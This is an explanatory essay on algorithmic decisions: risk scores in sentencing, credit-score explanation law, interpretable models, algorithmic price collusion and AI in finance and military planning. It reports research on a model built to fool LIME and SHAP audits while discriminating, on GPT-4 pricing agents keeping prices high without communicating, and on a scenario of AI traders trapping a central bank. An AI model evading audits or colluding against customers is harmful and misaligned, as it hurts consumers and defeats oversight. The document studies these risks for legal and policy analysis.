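The leading court decision on risk algorithms, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned a prison sentence, not bail. A Wisconsin judge had consulted a COMPAS report that rated Eric Loomis as high-risk, and sentenced him to six years. Loomis argued that his hearing was unfair because he could not test the accuracy of a score whose method was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that judges may consider such a score as long as it does not determine the sentence, and that the report must carry warnings, including one that the method is a trade secret. The court noted that Loomis could check the facts about himself on which the score was based.

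That answers only part of his objection. A defendant who can correct a wrong entry in his record still can't argue that the formula gives the entry too much weight, or that it predicts badly for people like him. The rule that a score may not determine the sentence is also hard to enforce, since a judge can always name other reasons. Kentucky's judges changed many decisions in response to a recommendation they were free to ignore.

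Most tools in use are simple tables of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Kentucky's table, which McKay reproduces, had 12 questions and a maximum of 24 points, with high risk starting at 14. A defendant got 7 points for being arrested while another case was pending, and 2 each for having no verified local address for the past year, an earlier failure to appear, and earlier misdemeanour convictions. Someone with all four scored 13 and got a recommendation against money bail. One more point, for having no verified means of support, would have made the same person high-risk and removed that recommendation.

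With such a table, anyone can predict the score exactly, and a defendant one point over the line can try to get back under it by proving that he has a job. He or his lawyer can also ask why a pending case counts for seven times as much as a violent conviction. The table makes arbitrary choices visible without making them less arbitrary, and people can fully understand a score that predicts poorly, as the PSA did in Dane County.

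A point table gives up most of an algorithm's capacity to find something new. Its designers decide which facts count, and it only adds them up, although two facts may mean more together than apart. In New York, boosted trees and a standard regression agreed on only 30.6% of the people they placed in the riskiest 1%. Among released defendants whom only the trees had flagged, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression had flagged. The loss varies by place, and the mid-Atlantic city's point table predicted misconduct almost as well as boosted trees did. Where the trees predict better, they do so by using combinations of facts that would be hard for a judge to state or a defendant to dispute.

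## Credit scoring: the right to an explanation and its price in accuracy

Lenders also have to choose between a point table that anyone can read and a more flexible model that may predict better, but rejected applicants have a stronger legal right to reasons than Loomis had. A credit score is an estimate of how likely a person is to pay what they owe. Lenders and specialist agencies calculate it from the records of past borrowers. Here a novel option is an approval or refusal that a loan officer would not have expected, because it depends on a combination of facts that officers never thought to look at. Such a refusal may save the lender from a bad loan, but the applicant will want to know the reason, and the lender may not be able to explain it briefly.

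### A refusal over ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that her finances were not good enough. When she asked how the company had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

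In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. She went back to court in Vienna, where the judges asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the formula, the value the formula gave to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

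The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. The CJEU suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. It also held that the company must explain any difference the Vienna court confirms between the real result and the one CK received.

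Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake therefore conflicted with the GDPR. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the judges left the method secret and required a warning about it.

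The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be true as well as clear. But a short explanation is hard for its recipient to check. The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score, whereas the CJEU left much of the checking to officials and judges, at least where a company claims secrecy. That protects people only if they complain and the officials know how to examine a scoring model. It can also be slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the judgment, and the dispute then went back to Vienna.

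### When a score counts as a decision

CK's right depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Credit agencies could argue that this article did not apply to them, because they only calculate the score and the lender refuses the loan.

After a lender turned down a woman known as OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods in general terms. It kept the individual factors and their weights secret and said that its business partners made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

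The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its formula, and the bank generally could not, because it doesn't know the formula. Once the score counts as a decision, the agency may produce it only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The person can also contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

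The CJEU's test depends on how lenders actually use a score, whereas in Wisconsin it was enough that the judge could have ignored the COMPAS score. A bank whose staff weigh other evidence, and sometimes lend despite a poor score, could argue that the score does not play the determining role the CJEU described. The boundary is difficult to draw because the judgment gives no percentage at which that argument would succeed.

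### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, except for detecting fraud. Article 86, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system to decide, such as the bank, must provide the explanation, even if a human made the final choice. Article 86 therefore covers refusals that Article 22 of the GDPR may not.

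Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, interpret their output, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their recommendations. It is uncertain whether this would help with unusual advice, since the doctors in the sepsis experiment seem to have judged advice by comparing it with their own plans rather than by reading the explanations.

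In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 14 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national enforcement authorities. A scoring system lawfully on the market by the new date doesn't have to meet the new requirements unless its design is significantly changed, which gives lenders a reason to keep old systems unchanged.

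By its wording, Article 86 has given people a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It is therefore unclear whether a rejected borrower can rely on the right before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

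American lenders' duty to explain covers more decisions but requires less detail. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a machine made the decision. The reasons must be specific, be the principal ones, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the standard quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023). However, the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. For example, a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had not lived there long enough.

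The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers these rules, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In May 2025, under a new administration, the bureau withdrew this circular along with 66 other guidance documents. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The consumer group NCLC notes in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

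Withdrawing guidance does not change the statute or the regulation, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit statement that using an opaque model does not excuse lenders from this duty, but the bureau may have restated it in a new circular in May 2026, as Liput (2026) reports in a trade-press column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*. The bureau also amended Regulation B in April 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the duty to give reasons. One of them removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it hurt a protected group more than others. A regulator could apply that test to an opaque model's results without understanding how the model produced them.

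### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

A lender that scores applicants with a point table can calculate the main reasons for a denial. The commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. An opaque model has no points to compare, so a lender that uses one must reconstruct the reasons after the decision.

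Suppose a model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. One applicant earns 22,000 euros a year and moved house six months ago. For people like her, the model's estimates depend on only two facts:

| | At the same address for a year or more | Moved within the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 24,000 euros or more | 4% | 4% |
| Income below 24,000 euros | 6% | 20% |

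Her risk is 20%, so the lender refuses. A feature attribution divides the blame between the facts. A widely used method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory. It starts from a reference person, changes one fact at a time until that person matches the applicant, and averages each fact's effect over every possible order of changes:

attribution of a fact = average over all orders of (risk after changing the fact − risk before).

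The reference is a settled person with the higher income, whose risk is 4%. If income changes first, it adds 2 percentage points, and the move then adds 14. If the move comes first, it adds nothing, and income then adds 16. Averaging the two orders attributes (2 + 16) ÷ 2 = 9 points to income and (14 + 0) ÷ 2 = 7 to the move, which together account for the whole difference of 16.

The sums are correct, but they could easily mislead the applicant. Changing either fact alone would get her accepted, yet subtracting income's 9 points from her 20% leaves 11%, and subtracting the move's 7 leaves 13%, so she would seem to need to change both. The points given to each fact also depend on the reference. If the lender had compared her with a settled person on the same low income, the move would have received all 14 points of the difference and income none. The lender could honestly send her two letters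 with different main reasons for the same decision.

A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by stating a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with 2,000 euros more income you would have been accepted". A program finds this change by searching for the smallest difference in the applicant's data that would take her below the limit. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies could explain decisions this way without revealing how their models work. The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data is similar to their idea.

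The statement about income is true, but so is "had you lived at your address for a year, you would have been accepted". If the lender gives her only the first, she won't learn that her time at that address mattered, so she won't think to check whether it has the right moving date. She may also still be rejected once she earns 24,000 euros, because the lender may have trained a new model with a different threshold by then.

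Explanations can also conceal what a model does. LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods, test a model on artificial applicants created by altering real applicants' data. Many of these artificial applicants have combinations of characteristics that no real person has. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that learned to recognise them and discriminated only against real applicants. In a test on German credit records, a model decided real cases by gender, but the explanations could attribute its decisions to an unrelated factor. Few lenders would do this deliberately, but a regulator can't treat an explanation that shows no discrimination as proof that the model doesn't discriminate. The regulator would have to examine the model's decisions on real applicants.

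### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and courts should use models simple enough for a person to follow from the data to the result, instead of relying on explanations of black box models. In her view, an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, because one that was right in every case would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model's decisions 90% of the time is wrong about one applicant in ten, and that applicant has no way of knowing.

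The obvious objection is that a simple model predicts less well. Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as income and past payments. Her reasoning starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For some small tolerance ε, the set of good models is

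all models whose error ≤ the lowest achievable error + ε.

If this set is large and varied, it is likely to contain at least one model that people can read. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), which Rudin wrote with Semenova and others, gives a reason to expect this when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illness, divorce or job loss, which no model can predict from the records. A complicated model therefore has less chance of being more accurate than a simple one.

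The same effect makes individual decisions look more arbitrary. Two models that each classify 73% of applicants correctly could disagree on up to 54% of them if they never made the same mistake. Good models share many errors in practice, but a person may still be refused only because the lender picked one of several equally accurate models, and no explanation of that model will include that fact.

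Rudin's main example is a competition that FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, held in 2018 with Google and several universities. FICO supplied records of about 10,000 people with credit lines secured on their homes, with 23 facts about each person. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected them to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team found that neural networks were less than one percentage point more accurate than much simpler statistical models, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The team therefore entered a readable model, which sorted the facts into small groups, scored each group and combined the scores into an overall risk. The entry did not win the main prize, but FICO gave it a special award.

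This is good evidence that an opaque model was unnecessary for those data, though it can't rule out a small loss of accuracy. If a fifth of the records were kept for testing, chance alone would typically move an accuracy of 73% by about one percentage point. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, a one-point loss would mean 1,000 more wrong predictions. The records also cover only people who had received credit, so they don't show which kind of model is better at finding good borrowers among people lenders usually refuse.

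### What readable models cost in accuracy

Broader comparisons mostly support Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 sets of tabular data from various fields, not only credit. An additive model gives each fact its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(years at address) + f₃(missed payments) + …

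Anyone can see from the income curve how much each salary contributes to the prediction. After 68,500 training runs, the team concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on data of this kind.

In *Understanding the Performance of Machine Learning Models to Predict Credit Default*, Alonso and Carbó (2021) used records from a large Spanish bank to estimate that replacing a simple regression with boosted trees could reduce the capital the bank had to hold against losses by 12.4% to 17%. That would be a large saving and a strong incentive to use the opaque model. But the regression lacked the flexible curves of newer additive models, so the estimate overstates what a bank would lose by choosing the best readable model. Alonso and Carbó also found that more complex models did not always predict better.

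Additive models can't represent the table above, where a recent move matters only for people on low incomes, unless their builders add a separate term for that pair of facts. Rudin argues that if an opaque model discovers a hidden pattern, a readable model may be able to use it too. That is true here, because "refuse if income is below 24,000 euros and the person moved within the past year" is a rule that anybody can read and dispute. A flexible model could therefore search for novel combinations, and people could write the important ones into a simple model. This approach would fail if the flexible model's advantage came from thousands of small combinations, or from raw bank transactions that don't come as a few meaningful facts.

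A lender can train an opaque model and a readable one on its own records and compare their accuracy. Rudin proposes that companies selling opaque models for important decisions should at least have to report how accurate a readable alternative would be. A stricter version of her proposal would forbid the opaque model whenever a readable one is as accurate. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires this comparison, so a lender may adopt an opaque model without knowing whether it is more accurate than a readable one.

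### London's defence of accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London disagrees with critics who prioritize explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that when knowledge of causes is shaky, careful testing of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of its results. Medicine's theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment may fail despite a convincing explanation or succeed without one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. London argues that insisting on a less accurate system because it is easier to understand would harm patients.

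His argument conflicts with Rudin's only if the readable model is less accurate, but in that case it carries weight in lending too. If a readable model wrongly refuses 1,000 more people who would have repaid, a clear letter explaining the refusal does little to make up for it. Someone who cares about applicants could reasonably prefer the opaque model.

But accuracy is harder to test in lending than in a drug trial, which follows both the people who received the drug and those who did not. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This selective labels problem is worst when a model leads the lender to refuse a new kind of applicant, because the lender then collects no repayment data that could show the model was wrong. A lender could reduce the problem by lending to a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, though some of them would not repay.

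Accuracy is also an average over many people, whereas an applicant needs to know whether the lender made a mistake about her. The GDPR separately lets people check the data a company holds on them, but they have more reason to look closely at an entry if they know it counted against them. Dun & Bradstreet's scores could have passed a test on thousands of customers without anyone discovering why a woman with very good credit on paper could not get a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

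## Pricing and trading: algorithms that learn to avoid competition

A more accurate credit model can benefit both the lender and the applicants whom an older model wrongly refused, but when a pricing program finds a way to earn more, the extra money may come from customers. Competition normally limits what sellers can charge, because each can win customers by undercutting the others. Sellers would all earn more if they kept their prices high, but then each would be tempted to undercut. Cartels try to prevent this by agreeing on prices, which is illegal. Tacit collusion means reaching the same result without an agreement, and economists have long thought that people find this very hard to do without talking to each other.

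### Two programs that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs could do it. In their simulated market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each firm leaves its price to a separate program. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

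where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither. If both firms charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price, so this is the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

In each period, both programs choose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly one. A program's only information about the market is its own profit and the two prices from the previous period, which can form 225 combinations. For each combination and each price it could charge next, the program stores an estimate of long-run profit, 3,375 estimates in all. After every period it updates one of them:

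new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the new situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much future profit counts. This method, Q-learning, values actions much as the AI Clinician did, but these programs can test prices instead of relying on old records. At first they choose prices at random. In the team's main experiment, the chance of a random choice was still 67% after 100,000 periods and fell to 2% after a million. The programs couldn't communicate, and their instructions included nothing about cooperation.

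Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm after learning, π_N the profit at competitive prices and π_M the profit at monopoly prices. Zero therefore means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. The team tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%.

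To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the response. In one common case, both programs had settled on 1.78. The profits in this table follow from the demand formula:

| Stage | Price of the program forced to cut | Price of the other program | Profit of the program forced to cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 |
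| Forced cut | 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| Next period | just above 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.25 |
| Following periods | rises gradually to 1.78 | rises gradually to 1.78 | returns to 0.32 |

The price cut earned an extra 0.04 once, and the price war that followed cost 0.07 in its first period alone. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. Cutting the price reduced a program's discounted long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

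Two further tests suggest that the high prices were not a failure to learn, with each program missing a chance to undercut. The gain was small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not punish a price cut. When they gave future profits little weight, so that punishment hardly mattered, the gain fell to 16%, and most of that could have come from rounding prices up to the nearest of the 15 options.

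An observer who knew the code could have predicted high profits, but not the prices. Both programs settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In 37% they settled on two different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled. The outcome depended on chance events during early experimentation.

Adding competitors weakened collusion but did not end it. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Calvano and colleagues cite a review of laboratory experiments, which found that people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours. Some newer experiments, though, have found levels of collusion among people similar to those among the programs.

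### Would this happen in a real market?

In one typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour was stable, or about eight years with a new price every five minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but each pair of programs had learned to coordinate in its own way. When the team matched trained programs with new partners, the gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so training in advance would help, but a firm would still go through a period of poor results.

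The results also depend on the design of the market and the programs. When a competitor entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60%, and the punishments were mild enough that cutting the price was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Other researchers have found that merely telling such programs that lower prices sell more can change the results considerably. Calvano and colleagues present their experiment as a proof of concept, and it convincingly shows that collusion can appear without anyone intending it. But it gives little idea of how often this would happen among the different programs that real firms use.

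In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) addressed the problem of speed by using programs that need no further training. They had GPT-4 set each firm's prices in the same kind of market. Each period, the model received its costs, notes it had written for itself, and a record of prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 periods. They told it to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was also a computer.

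Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods. The team ran the experiment 21 times with each of two slightly different sets of instructions. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder gave GPT-4 no new information, so it seems to have worked by changing what the model focused on. A manager who wrote the first version would have had no reason to think it was anti-competitive.

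Concern about price wars, which appeared in the models' notes, may partly explain their high prices. To test this, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period in each run and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This concern can't be the full explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war. But the test is better evidence than a model's own account of its reasons, because the researchers changed the stated reason and measured the effect on the price.

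The findings also held for GPT-5.2, for firms using different pricing programs, and for markets with random disturbances. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market among themselves without communicating. It also reports work on online platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in customers' AI shopping assistants.

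This behavior is less strange than move 37. Fish and colleagues cite a study of human managers in which those with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut their competitors and earned less. The programs have found a strategy that good managers already know, and they differ from people mainly in how reliably they keep prices high without discussing it.

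### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred the dates from sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

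Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because a station might adopt it when its business was changing anyway. The team therefore used adoption decisions made by each brand's national headquarters, which affect whether a station gets the software but probably have little to do with local conditions.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting pricing algorithms raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted an algorithm but rose by 28% when both did. A 28% increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents.

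Weaker competition explains this pattern much better than software that merely judged customers better, since such software would also benefit a station without competitors. But the team never saw the software, so it may have counted some stations as adopters that weren't. The method also fails if headquarters made other changes at the same time and these affected only stations with competitors. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts as in the simulation. Two stations might instead have bought software from the same supplier, a possibility that two of the researchers discuss in Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team knew of no direct evidence that any brand or software company had broken the law.

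### Trading programs that hold back

In financial markets, programs can go through millions of interactions in days, so slow learning is less of an obstacle. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators who know an asset's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Buying pushes the price up towards that value and reduces everyone's profit, so colluding means trading less.

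Suppose an asset's price starts at 100, two speculators know that it is worth 112, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. Leaving out all other traders, their options are:

| What the two speculators do | Price | Profit of the first | Profit of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete, buying 4 units each | 108 | 16 | 16 |
| Hold back, buying 3 units each | 106 | 18 | 18 |
| The first buys 4.5, the second 3 | 107.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

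The pair does best when both hold back, but each can gain by not doing so. Holding back also leaves the price at 106 instead of 108, further from the true value of 112, so everyone who relies on the price is worse informed. With more collusion, prices in the simulations were less accurate and it was harder to trade without moving them.

The programs reached collusive profits in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading and many other investors ignored news about the asset, so the price showed whether the speculators had held back. The programs then learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one, which resembles the price war in Calvano's market.

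When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for this to work, yet the programs still traded less than competitors would. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning error they call "artificial stupidity". If an aggressive trade loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of how profitable such trades are and stops making them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the trade makes money through good luck, the program repeats it, and the new results soon correct the estimate. Errors from bad luck therefore last longer, and they mainly affect aggressive trades, whose results vary most.

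Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. This is partly a dispute about words, because Dou and colleagues define collusion by its effects. But the objection has some force against the second mechanism, which involves no punishment and so wouldn't count as collusion by Calvano's definition either. That mechanism may also be fragile. All the speculators in the main simulations used the same algorithm, and a firm with a better one could exploit the others' excessive caution. Dou and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that no firm would upgrade, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. This argument is weak, since the first firm to upgrade would profit until the rest caught up, as a cartel member does when it secretly cuts its price.

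Some evidence suggests that variety among programs makes coordination harder. *Ex Machina* simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund that suffers if too many leave at once. Q-learning investors coordinated but withdrew too early. Language models came closer to what economic theory predicts, but they coordinated less because their beliefs differed.

### A law that looks for an agreement

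Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Prosecutors normally look for messages or meetings in which competitors reached an agreement. Firms may legally watch and respond to each other's prices, even if prices end up high. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities have tolerated this partly because they thought people could rarely keep prices high that way. If programs can do so easily, tolerating it may be a mistake.

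In the simulated markets, each firm only told a program to make money. The firms made no agreement, so no document would show one. Customers can therefore suffer the same harm as under a cartel without anyone being legally accountable. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. He was describing what the department expects of a company's efforts to obey the law. A company could meet that standard, understand its program thoroughly and still charge collusive prices without agreeing on them with anyone.

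Recent legal changes mainly concern software that competitors share. RealPage sells American landlords a program that recommends rents. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that competing landlords were pooling private data through the program. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old. In 2025, New York banned landlords from using software that coordinates their rents. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to follow its prices. It also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

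The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under its user's control, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming the algorithm. However, EU law still requires an agreement or other concerted conduct. These changes make it harder to run a cartel through a common supplier, but they do not clearly cover two separate programs that each respond to public prices.

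Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain a suspected program and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. This would work best for a program like theirs, which stores its response to every price in a table. A language model's behavior might depend on a few words in its instructions, so the authority would also need the exact instructions and notes the firm had used. Companies have reason to keep such details private. According to Fish and colleagues, one prominent law firm advises clients not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret it as a signal to competitors. Publishing this information might help customers understand a price, but it might also make collusion, or an accusation of it, more likely.

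Even when a test reveals collusive behaviour, it isn't obvious what a court should order. A ban on responding to competitors' prices would also stop a firm from matching their price cuts.

### Brunnermeier's "asymmetric understanding"

In August 2026, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier presented *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* to central bankers at their annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In the paper, he considers what would happen if such programs dominated finance, and distinguishes asymmetric information, a familiar idea in economics, from what he calls asymmetric understanding.

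With asymmetric information, one side knows a fact that the other doesn't. For example, the seller of a used car may know that the gearbox is failing. The buyer doesn't know this, but understands what a failing gearbox is, and can ask about it, pay for an inspection or demand a guarantee. With asymmetric understanding, an AI system can predict how people will respond, but its own decisions depend on patterns that people have no concepts for. Asking for more information about those decisions doesn't help if nobody can interpret the answer.

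Central banks would be especially exposed, because they influence the economy largely through what traders expect them to do. In Brunnermeier's scenario, AI traders could predict the bank's reactions better than the bank could predict theirs, and might create a crisis that forced the bank to rescue them. In his slides, Brunnermeier compares such a trap to AlphaGo's move 37, because the bank wouldn't recognise it until it was too late.

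This is why Brunnermeier favours simple, blunt rules. Suppose a finely adjusted rule is worth 10 to the economy if traders respond as expected and −20 if they find a way to exploit it, while a blunt rule is worth 6 in the first case and 2 in the second. The finely adjusted rule is better on average if the chance of exploitation is below about 15%. But a central bank that doesn't understand the traders can't estimate that chance, so he recommends choosing the rule whose worst result is least bad, which here is the blunt one. He also wants central banks to stop hinting vaguely at what they might do, because AI traders could work out the rule behind the hints unless the choice was truly random.

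His other main proposal is a part of the market where only people may trade. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* quotes him as accepting that this slower venue might see little business in normal times. It would still preserve human skills, and essential trading could move there in a crisis that nobody could explain. The proposal is less convincing if traders there can see prices from the main market, since they would probably copy them and spread the panic to their own venue.

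Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative, adverse scenario, and he thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its risks. The central bankers at the symposium were more concerned with immediate problems, as Saphir reported for Reuters. The economist Raghuram Rajan, who gave the official response, doubted that AI changes as much as Brunnermeier thinks. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, he asks whether people are any easier to explain or to align with their employers' goals. Banks already protect themselves against borrowers and traders they don't fully understand by demanding collateral and limiting how much anyone can borrow. Central banks could also use AI, so there would be people with AI on both sides. Rajan concludes that policy changes need more experience and debate.

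The pricing experiments support a milder version of Brunnermeier's claim. In his introduction, he describes an AI system's decision rule as something people can't interpret "even in principle", though he later treats explainability as a matter of degree. Calvano and colleagues could look up what their programs would do after any combination of prices, and the main pattern was one that economists had described decades earlier. But they could not give a general summary of the programs' complete strategies, even with only 225 situations to consider. A trading system built on a modern neural network would be far harder to interpret, and its owner would have little reason to let a central bank examine it.

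## Military planning and simulated nuclear crises

Military planners also have to anticipate how others will respond, including opponents who are trying to surprise them. A planning staff normally offers its commander a few courses of action, which are plans for what each force will do and when. The staff rarely has time to write more, and it tends to start from what its members learned in training. Software can write many more. If some are plans no trained officer would have thought of, the enemy is less likely to foresee them, but the commander may also find it harder to tell whether they would work.

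### Battle plans in eight seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, that compared military staff with planning software. In the second, both had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is roughly 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

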